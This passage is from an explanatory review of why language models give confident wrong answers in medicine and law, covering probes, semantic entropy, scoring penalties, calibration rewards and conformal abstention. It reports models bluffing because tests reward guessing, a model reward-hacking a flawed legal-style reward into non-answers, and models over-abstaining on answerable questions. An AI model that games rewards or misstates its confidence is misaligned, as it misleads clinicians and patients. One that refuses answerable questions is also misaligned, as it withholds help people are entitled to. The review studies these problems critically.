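The signal seems to track whether the name is familiar, so it can be active even when the model hasn't learned the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Strongly suppressing those features made the model decline to answer.

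A similar misfire could explain some wrong doses. Meropenem is a well-known antibiotic, so its name might suppress the "can't answer" features even when the question is about a two-year-old on kidney replacement therapy. This is a conjecture, because nobody has traced such an answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

Other researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answer would turn out to be right. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model began its written reasoning.

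A probe of a model's internal activity can be much more informative than the model's answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model judged whether conclusions followed from given premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although "no" was correct in half the cases. A probe separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.96. But another probe still scored 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, which means that much of the signal came from the conclusion's wording rather than a judgment about whether it followed.

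Probes may also be responding to how hard a question is, the same problem that Kadavath and colleagues faced. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions once the analysis accounted for their difficulty, but it still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A doctor could use a warning based only on difficulty, but it would be weak evidence that the model has access to the limits of its own knowledge.

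*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the result looked plausible. This would be a serious weakness for drug doses, since 350 mg looks about as plausible as 210 mg. The finding covers only the models and task in that study.

If a model already has an internal signal that it is guessing, training should be able to teach it to report that signal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately, and afterward it stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers. Based on the model's internal activity, the training appeared to change mainly the late step that turns an existing signal into a stated confidence.

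### Semantic entropy, worked on five answers

Doctors and lawyers usually can't see inside the models they use, but they can ask the same question several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of how much those answers vary in meaning.

Their software first samples several answers to the same question. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are. The simplest version uses only the number of answers in each group:

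$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

Suppose we ask for the six-hourly dose of intravenous acetaminophen for a 14 kg child, which is 210 mg. A model gives these five invented answers:

- "210 mg"
- "210 milligrams"
- "15 mg/kg, which is 210 mg"
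- "350 mg"
- "140 mg"

The first three form one group with a share of 0.6, and the other two form groups of 0.2 each. The entropy is

$$0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.2 \times 1.61 + 0.2 \times 1.61 = 0.95$$

Without grouping by meaning, all five answers would count as different and the entropy would be 1.61, the highest value possible for five answers. The table compares this result with three other cases:

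| Five answers | Entropy | Does the score warn the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Three mean 210 mg, one 350 mg, one 140 mg | 0.95 | Yes |
| Five different doses | 1.61 | Yes, strongly |
| All mean 210 mg, the right dose | 0 | No |
| All mean 350 mg, a dangerous dose | 0 | No |

The method's main weakness is that it misses consistent errors. A model that has learned 25 mg/kg instead of 15 will give 350 mg every time, and its entropy will be as low as that of a model that always gives the right dose. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't suited to such errors, which can be learned from mistakes in the training text. They designed it for arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next. For instance, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

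Arbitrary errors seem to be common. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, usually with ten answers per question. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. The classifier did worse when the new questions differed from its training questions. The models date from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

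The software can also group answers incorrectly. It treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began, so it overstated the uncertainty. In the dosing example, it could make the same mistake with "15 mg/kg" and "210 mg" if it ignored the child's weight.

The score also applies to the question, not to any one answer. A doctor who received "210 mg" would get the same warning as one who received "350 mg," and both would have good reason to look up the dose.

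### Confidence on medical questions

Research on radiology suggests that consistent errors are a serious problem in medicine. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, asked eight open models about medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning and estimated the model's confidence from how much the answers agreed.

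| Model | Right | Average confidence | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56% | 86% | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61% | 94% | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65% | 95% | 30 |
| InternVL3 2B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| InternVL3 8B | 62% | 81% | 19 |
| InternVL3 38B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 43% | 64% | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 47% | 75% | 28 |

Qwen3-VL 32B had an average confidence of 95 percent but was right only 65 percent of the time. It must often have repeated the same wrong answer, and semantic entropy would miss those errors. The larger model was better calibrated in eight of 15 comparisons with a smaller model from the same family, and worse calibrated in the other seven.

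The models were more overconfident on open questions than on closed ones, which have a fixed set of answers such as yes or no. When Byun and colleagues asked the mid-sized models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average calibration error was 0.42 on open questions and 0.24 on closed ones.

A simple correction reduced both errors to about 0.04. The researchers compared the stated percentages with actual accuracy on one set of questions, then used the result to adjust the percentages on other questions. If answers given with 95 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time, the correction changes 95 to roughly 60.

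This correction brings average confidence in line with accuracy but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. It lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike and keeps them in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the AUROC was only 0.55 on closed questions with confidence measured by agreement. Adding a separate measure of whether the answer depended on the image raised the AUROC by about five percentage points on average.

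Other medical tests give very different results. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to US medical licensing questions an average probability of 96 percent, 93 percent of them were right. Similarly confident answers from GPT-3.5 were right only 55 percent of the time. The models in the 2026 painkiller study by Kousar and colleagues were also poorly calibrated. These studies used different models, question formats and measures of confidence, so they can't show whether calibration is worse in radiology than in pharmacy.

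### Does "miscalibration" explain the errors?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that poor calibration underlies many failures besides false answers. Their examples include GPT-4o choosing 7 more than 60 percent of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, models filling stories about Black characters with stereotyped slang, and a model using a thousand tokens to reason about 2 + 3. They analyze each failure by comparing the range of outputs a model produces with the range it should produce.

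Hu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their framework explains these failures. They call it "diagnostic rather than causal" and say that miscalibration need not be the sole root cause, but later they describe the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty as the "root" that researchers should target.

Hu and colleagues define semantic miscalibration as expressed confidence that doesn't reflect whether a claim is correct. A wrong dose stated with great confidence fits that definition, so calling the model miscalibrated restates the error without explaining its cause.

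Researchers can also test for a common cause. If a single fault produced both the confident wrong doses and the stereotyped stories, repairing it should reduce both. Hu and colleagues say they are not claiming that one solution would fix all the failures they discuss. They argue only that the failures share a structure, which is compatible with several unrelated causes.

They also dismiss retrieval as a patch because it supplies facts without correcting the model's internal confidence. The criticism is fair if the goal is a model that can recognize its own limits. But if a model gives a wrong dose from memory and the right one after reading the label, missing knowledge was at least part of the cause. Better calibration alone would have led the model to attach a warning to the wrong dose or give no dose. The patient would be safer, but the doctor would still have to find the right dose elsewhere.

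Calibration is worth measuring even if poor calibration is not a common cause of hallucinations. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time, but only one gives low confidence to its wrong answers, that model is much more useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, so developers only need to add a confidence score.

The better causal evidence concerns narrower mechanisms. Anthropic produced a hallucination by activating the features for a known answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues raised a model's confidence only by presenting an answer as its own. Comparisons of pretrained and post-trained models show that post-training often worsens the calibration of a well-calibrated model. Hu and colleagues attribute part of this damage to scoring answers only as right or wrong, which gives a model no credit for answering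 "I don't know".

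## Would models guess less if guessing were not rewarded?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so answering "I don't know" to a question about a dose scores no better than making one up. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why hallucinations persist after post-training. Developers choose their data, designs and training methods partly by test scores, and a method that makes a model answer "I don't know" more often tends to lower those scores.

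If this explanation is right, a different scoring rule should produce models that guess less. Researchers have tried telling already trained models the scoring rule and changing the rewards during training.

### Why a guess always pays

Suppose a test asks for someone's birthday and a model has no information about it. OpenAI points out that guessing "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses scores slightly higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know."

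Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers to a question, at least one answer must have some chance of being right. That answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten well-known tests from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know." The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale. It may still favor bluffing, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user but 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

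One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, but a model that got every question wrong with 0 percent confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

Guessing can also distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 20.6 percent for o4-mini, which almost never declines to answer, and 16.0 percent for GPT-5 mini, which often does. When they told both models to make their best guess because only right answers earned credit, GPT-5 mini rose to 21.8 percent and overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2 percent. But GPT-5 mini's error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent, which is nearly ten extra wrong answers for every extra right one.

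### When is an answer worth the risk?

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile only when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Take a dose that a model has a 60 percent chance of getting right:

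| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, then giving a dose that has a 60 percent chance of being correct earns 0.6 points on average, so abstaining is again the better choice.

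The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake does. Setting *L* at 9 means that one wrong dose cancels out nine right ones. That seems reasonable for a doctor with a drug reference within reach, who loses perhaps a minute when the model declines to answer. It would be far too strict for someone trying to remember the name of a film.

Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can consider it when deciding whether to guess, as a student would.

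The rule works only if the model has a good estimate of *p*. A model that has learned a dose of 25 mg/kg instead of the correct 15 mg/kg, and is 95 percent sure of it, will give that wrong dose at every penalty in the table.

### What happened when the test stated its rules

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

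The table gives the average score per question. At *L* = 0 this is the same as accuracy.

| Model | Rule unstated, *L* = 0 | Rule unstated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
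| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The error rate when the rule is unstated is the first column of scores minus the second. The check cut this rate from 28 to 9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44 to 14 percent for GPT-5. But it also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who ranked methods by accuracy would reject it.

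When the rule was stated, the check raised every score, including accuracy. Accuracy does not penalize errors (*L* = 0), which makes abstaining pointless, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. The accuracy gain therefore shows the value of a second try and provides little evidence about abstention.

Stating the rule helped even without the check. At *L* = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models also abstained more as the threshold rose.

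The models abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at *L* = 9 means that fewer than 90 percent of the answers a model gave were right, which is below the break-even rate for that penalty.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they question a chatbot, so tests without stated rules are closer to ordinary use. Their grading also does not account for replies such as "I would guess 1987," which may be the most useful reply an unsure model can give. They ran the models on default settings, so the scores are not a fair comparison between companies.

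Models can also be sensitive to the wording of a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told several models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage sure, and tested 20 paraphrases of this instruction on Gemma 3 27B, a small open model. At a threshold of 100 percent, the model should have declined every question, because confidence cannot exceed 100 percent. With seven of the 20 paraphrases, it still answered at least a fifth of the questions.

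More fundamentally, the SimpleQA experiment tested finished models without training any, so it can't show that better leaderboards would lead to models that guess less when a user states no rules. Training experiments come closer to answering that.

### Paying a model for honest confidence

When developers train a model to reason in writing, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and changed the reward to

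$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

To see why, suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right. Averaging the reward over both outcomes gives

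$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so both overstating and understating confidence cost the model something. What remains is *p*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For the dose with a 60 percent chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
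|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

The formula has to keep the reward for correctness. With the Brier term alone, a model could score a perfect 0 by recommending an absurd dose with 0 percent confidence, while an answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 60 percent would average −0.24.

Some proper scoring rules fail even with the correctness term. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another standard choice, has no limit on its penalties. Under that score, the honest 60 percent answer would average −0.07, less than the 0 the absurd dose would still earn.

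They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For many questions they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

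| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on similar questions and lowered accuracy by less than a point. This is good evidence that the reward affects how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, because both training methods started from the same model.

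Rewarding guesses explains only part of the overconfidence in these results. On the other question sets, the ordinary reward raised the calibration error only from 0.40 to 0.46, so most of the overconfidence was there before the model was rewarded for guessing. Removing that reward would presumably leave the error near 0.40. A reward for honesty lowered the error to 0.21, which is still too high to take the stated percentages literally.

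A model trained this way still answers every question, and the user or the surrounding software decides which answers are too doubtful to use. Other methods train the model itself to abstain. *TruthRL*, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which by the rule above sets a threshold of 50 percent. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), changing the penalty for errors generally requires retraining the model or using a different one. A hospital that wants a 90 percent threshold couldn't simply make a model trained for 50 percent more cautious.

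*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this by training on batches of questions. It finds the confidence cutoff that would keep errors in a batch within a chosen limit, then rewards confidence scores that let the model answer more questions without exceeding that limit. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to decide whether to show its answer. On one set of trivia questions, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) found that such a program showed more answers, with a smaller share of wrong ones, than a calibrated confidence filter did. The researchers do not claim that it abstains reliably on other kinds of questions.

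### Medical and legal training runs

Guessing can also raise scores on long medical answers. Graders often mark these answers against a list of points that a good answer should cover. If they don't deduct marks for mistakes, a model can keep adding material, which gives it more chances to match a point on the list.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) compared this kind of scoring with a version that subtracts credit for incorrect content. Models trained without the deduction earned higher rewards during training, about 0.79 against 0.75, but did worse on medical tests, averaging 49.26 against 51.51. The model trained with deductions also wrote the shortest answers of those compared. The gain in test scores is modest, and the average combines many aspects of quality, so it doesn't measure how many false statements the deduction prevented.

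Researchers have also adapted confidence rewards to medical images. *CARE* (2026) rewards a model for confidence in right answers about images and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence score to a whole radiology report or to each sentence in it. Sentence scores seem more useful, because a radiologist could go straight to a doubtful finding. The method is meant to improve the scores, and it leaves the quality of the reports unchanged.

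In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a deliberately flawed reward to train the open model Qwen3-8B to sound like a lawyer. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the reply gave a correct answer or any answer at all. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the share of replies containing a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0 percent before training to 10.9 percent afterward, and the average reply grew from 107 words to 193.

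Part of the collapse may have happened because the model ran out of room. The software cut off replies at 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell this apart from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. They also checked whether the case names in the trained model's replies had a plausible form, and all of them did. As with *Varghese*, the only way to tell whether a case exists would be to look it up in a database.

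The experiment shows that a model can almost stop answering when non-answers are not penalized and it is rewarded for something other than correctness. It doesn't show that training for abstention fails in law, because the reward had nothing to do with honesty.

### Choosing a cutoff with a guarantee

Software that hides doubtful answers needs a cutoff, which developers often choose by trial and error. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) objects that several abstention systems for medical questions use cutoffs with no guarantee about errors. Conformal abstention is a statistical method that provides such a guarantee.

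Suppose a hospital wants no more than 5 percent of its dosing questions to end in a wrong answer. It collects 499 questions with known answers, runs the model on them and records each answer with a confidence score. It then chooses the lowest cutoff that satisfies

$$\frac{W + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where *n* is the number of questions, *W* is how many of them the system would answer wrongly at that cutoff, and *α* is the 5 percent limit. With 499 questions, *W* can be at most 24. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next question is an error too. The chance that a new question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5 percent.

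The guarantee doesn't require the confidence scores to be calibrated. If the scores poorly separate right answers from wrong ones, the hospital has to set a higher cutoff, and the system declines more questions. If the model makes many errors with complete confidence, the system has to decline every question.

The method assumes that new questions come from the same pool as the 499. The guarantee no longer holds if a hospital tests the system on adult doses and then uses it on a children's ward, or if the developer updates the model. A new guideline can also make some of the known answers wrong.

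Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee only limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only 10 percent of questions, half of its answers could be wrong and the overall error rate would still be 5 percent. The overall rate can also be low while the error rate is high for a small group of patients, such as children.

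*Unanimously Wrong* bases its abstentions on how several medical models reach agreement, since agreement alone may reflect a shared error. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies conformal methods to medical multiple-choice questions and finds that leaving out key details changed the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. This is worrying because a model should become much less sure of a child's dose when the question omits the child's weight.

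### Questions a model could have answered

Rewarding models for abstaining may also make them withhold answers they would have got right. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question offered the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering." A second version replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice.

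The last column below follows approximately from the rates that Wilcox and colleagues report.

| Model | Declined, right answer offered | Declined, right answer removed | Right among attempts, right answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
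| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false because a right answer was available. But a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to decline even when it is listed. When the right answer was listed, Astra answered only 37 percent of the questions and got about 90 percent of those right, while Terra answered all of them and got about half right. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, Astra would average about 0.25 points per question and Terra about −0.9. An error penalty would therefore reward much of what looks like excessive caution.

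Claude Sonnet 5's abstentions are harder to defend, because it declined nearly half the questions and was no more accurate on those it answered than the Gemini models, which declined about 6 percent.

Removing the right answer from the options raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Astra still chose a wrong option 26 percent of the time, so its high accuracy depended partly on seeing the right answer in the list. A doctor typing a question into a chatbot doesn't provide such a list. The test is also rough, because language models wrote the questions and the wrong options, and no Arctic scientist checked them.

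A better test of whether an abstention was unnecessary is how the same model would have answered without the extra training. *DeclineCraft* (2026) applied this test to two small models trained to abstain with Trust-Align. The smaller one declined 395 answerable questions. Other systems got 65.7 percent of these right on average, but before the training the model itself got only 43.2 percent. At a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, it was therefore right to decline them as a group. The larger one declined 401, of which it had got 52.4 percent right before the training, so declining them slightly lowered its score.

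The more serious problem is that neither model became clearly more reliable on the questions it still attempted. The smaller model's accuracy on those questions rose from 50.3 percent in its earlier version to 52.2 percent, while the larger model's fell from 60.5 to 57.4 percent. A model that abstains well should withhold mainly wrong answers, so the answers it still gives should be more accurate.

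Models can decline unanswerable questions without also declining many answerable ones. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about people who don't exist. Qwen3-8B declined all of the unanswerable questions but also 36 percent of the answerable ones. The newer Qwen3.5-9B declined 92 percent of the unanswerable questions and only 6 percent of the answerable ones. However, the models may have been reacting partly to phrasing, because a simple program using only words and letter sequences could distinguish the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.98.

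Telling a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it should answer. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026), GPT-4o's hallucination rate on 50 questions fell from 30 percent to zero when it was told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, but the model also declined one of the ten questions it should have answered. Ten questions are too few to establish a rate, and GPT-4o is an old model.

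### Have developers changed their scoring?

Some AI developers treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer, at least in part. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numbers to them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

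New tests have begun to give credit for abstaining, but the credit can be small. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), citing Kalai and colleagues, gives a model one point for admitting that it doesn't recognize the subject of a question. A full answer can earn three points, one for each requested fact. A model that would get more than one fact right on average therefore still scores higher by answering, and the test deducts nothing for wrong facts.

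Other recent work keeps the old scoring. *Medmarks* (2026) is a collection of medical tests that developers can also use for training. In its trial run on exam questions and case diagnoses, the model earned a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one.

OpenAI argues that adding a few tests won't reduce guessing as long as the main leaderboards reward lucky guesses. Its own models don't seem to follow a single policy on when to guess. In the Arctic test, GPT-5.6 Terra never declined a question that offered the right answer, while Astra declined most of them. Developers rarely publish the rewards they use in training, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra declined so often because it was penalized for wrong answers.

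## Do models weigh evidence, or repeat what they are given?

A model that declines to guess from memory can still give a wrong dose if its input contains one. The figure might come from an old leaflet, a hospital note or the user's own question, and the model has to judge how reliable it is. Doctors and lawyers make the same judgment every day, each profession in its own way.

### How doctors and lawyers rank their sources

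Doctors rank evidence mainly by how well the method behind it guards against error. A large randomized trial outranks a case report, because a single patient might have recovered without the drug. A drug's current label outranks an older version, because the recommended dose may have changed after new safety reports. But a case report of a rare and deadly reaction still deserves attention if no trial was large enough to detect it.

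Lawyers rank a decision by which court made it and whether it still stands. Decisions of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, bind federal trial judges there. A decision from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is only persuasive, so a Florida judge may ignore it. An overruled case carries no authority on the point that the later court rejected, however good its reasoning and however many older opinions cite it.

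Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* that medical claims rest on a fairly stable biology, while a legal claim can be true in one jurisdiction or year and false in another. This contrast is slightly overstated, since medical guidelines and drug labels change too. But lawyers do face a particular difficulty, because the text of an opinion doesn't change when a later court overrules it, so reading it more carefully won't reveal that it has been overruled.

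### How far should a document change a belief?

For a fact such as a dose, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that a child's dose is 15 mg/kg and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 25. It then reads a document that gives 25. If the source is right with probability *r*, and 15 and 25 are the only possibilities, the probability that 25 is correct becomes

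$$P(25 \mid \text{document}) = \frac{0.1\,r}{0.1\,r + 0.9\,(1-r)}$$

The top of the fraction is the chance that the dose is 25 and the source reports it correctly. The second term at the bottom is the chance that the dose is 15 and the source has it wrong. With some invented reliabilities, the results are:

| Source | Reliability *r* | Probability that 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 10% |
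| Anonymous web page | 60% | 14% |
| Old leaflet | 90% | 50% |
| Current label | 99% | 92% |

The model should switch to 25 only if the source is more reliable than its own memory, which here means right more than 90 percent of the time. This requires estimating both how often its memory is right (calibration) and how often the source is right (weighing evidence), and the model can get either estimate wrong even when the other is correct.

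Agreement between sources counts as evidence only if they are independent. A second web page that gave 25 independently of the first would raise the probability from 14 to 20 percent, but one that copied the first would leave it at 14 percent.

In law, the same calculation can help establish whether a case exists or whether a later court overruled it. Once a lawyer knows the answer, legal rules, not probability, determine how much authority the case has.

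### Diseases and laboratory tests that don't exist

The simplest way to test whether a model checks its input is to include something false. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 invented patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The fabrications included "Casper-Lew Syndrome" and "renal stormblood rebound echo" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, 2025). The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

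Hallucination rates ranged from 50 to 82 percent, depending on the model and the settings. Making the models always choose their most probable next token did not significantly lower these rates, so random choices between tokens don't explain the errors. A warning lowered the average rate from 66 to 44 percent, and GPT-4o's from 53 to 23 percent. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the warning as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate.

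Omar, Agbareia and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to about 8 percent. The model could evidently identify most of the fabrications as suspicious, but by default it treated what the user wrote as true.

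That default is partly justified, because when a doctor mentions an unfamiliar test, it usually exists. But this doesn't justify explaining in detail how a nonexistent test works.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because every case contained a fabricated detail. A model that rejected every unfamiliar term would get a perfect score, but it would be little use to a specialist in rare diseases because it would reject real conditions too. Cases with rare but real conditions are needed to test whether the warning helps a model tell real terms from fabricated ones or just makes it reject more of both.

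Models can also give answers when the evidence is missing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an experiment in which Siddharth Vohra asked models about medical images without attaching any. In 18 percent of cases, the models made up a diagnosis from the patient's age, gender and race. When the missing image was a chest X-ray, GPT-5 diagnosed about 77 percent of young Black patients with the lung disease sarcoidosis.

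### Drugs that only sound real

Drug names offer a cleaner test, because their endings indicate the class of drug. The ending "-cillin" marks a penicillin, so anyone with medical training will guess that "dimicillin", which is not a real drug, is an antibiotic.

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on real and invented drug names. They took more than 600 drug-name endings from a list kept by the American Medical Association. For each ending, they used three names: a real drug (ampicillin), an invented stem with the real ending (dimicillin), and the same stem with an invented ending (dimiglimto). They asked the models what each drug was or whether it worked for a particular condition.

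The models treated names like dimicillin as real drugs more often than names like dimiglimto. In the multiple-choice version, larger models were more likely to choose the definition that the ending implied, even though "non-existent drug" was one of the options. Extra medical training didn't protect against the error. In the open questions, two small models with such training were the most likely to accept fake drugs as real, and they often accepted even the complete nonsense names. Models also accepted ordinary words with a real drug ending, such as "tablecillin."

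The same researchers measured how much of a model's apparent knowledge of *real* drugs comes from their endings. Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.95 for ampicillin, 0.75 for dimicillin and 0.15 for dimiglimto (these figures are invented). The ending alone accounts for

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.15}{0.95 - 0.15} = 0.75$$

or three-quarters of the difference between the real name and nonsense. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, relied mainly on the ending for 206 of 653 real drugs and mainly on the whole name for 157. For another 250, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. The models rarely mentioned that they were relying on the ending.

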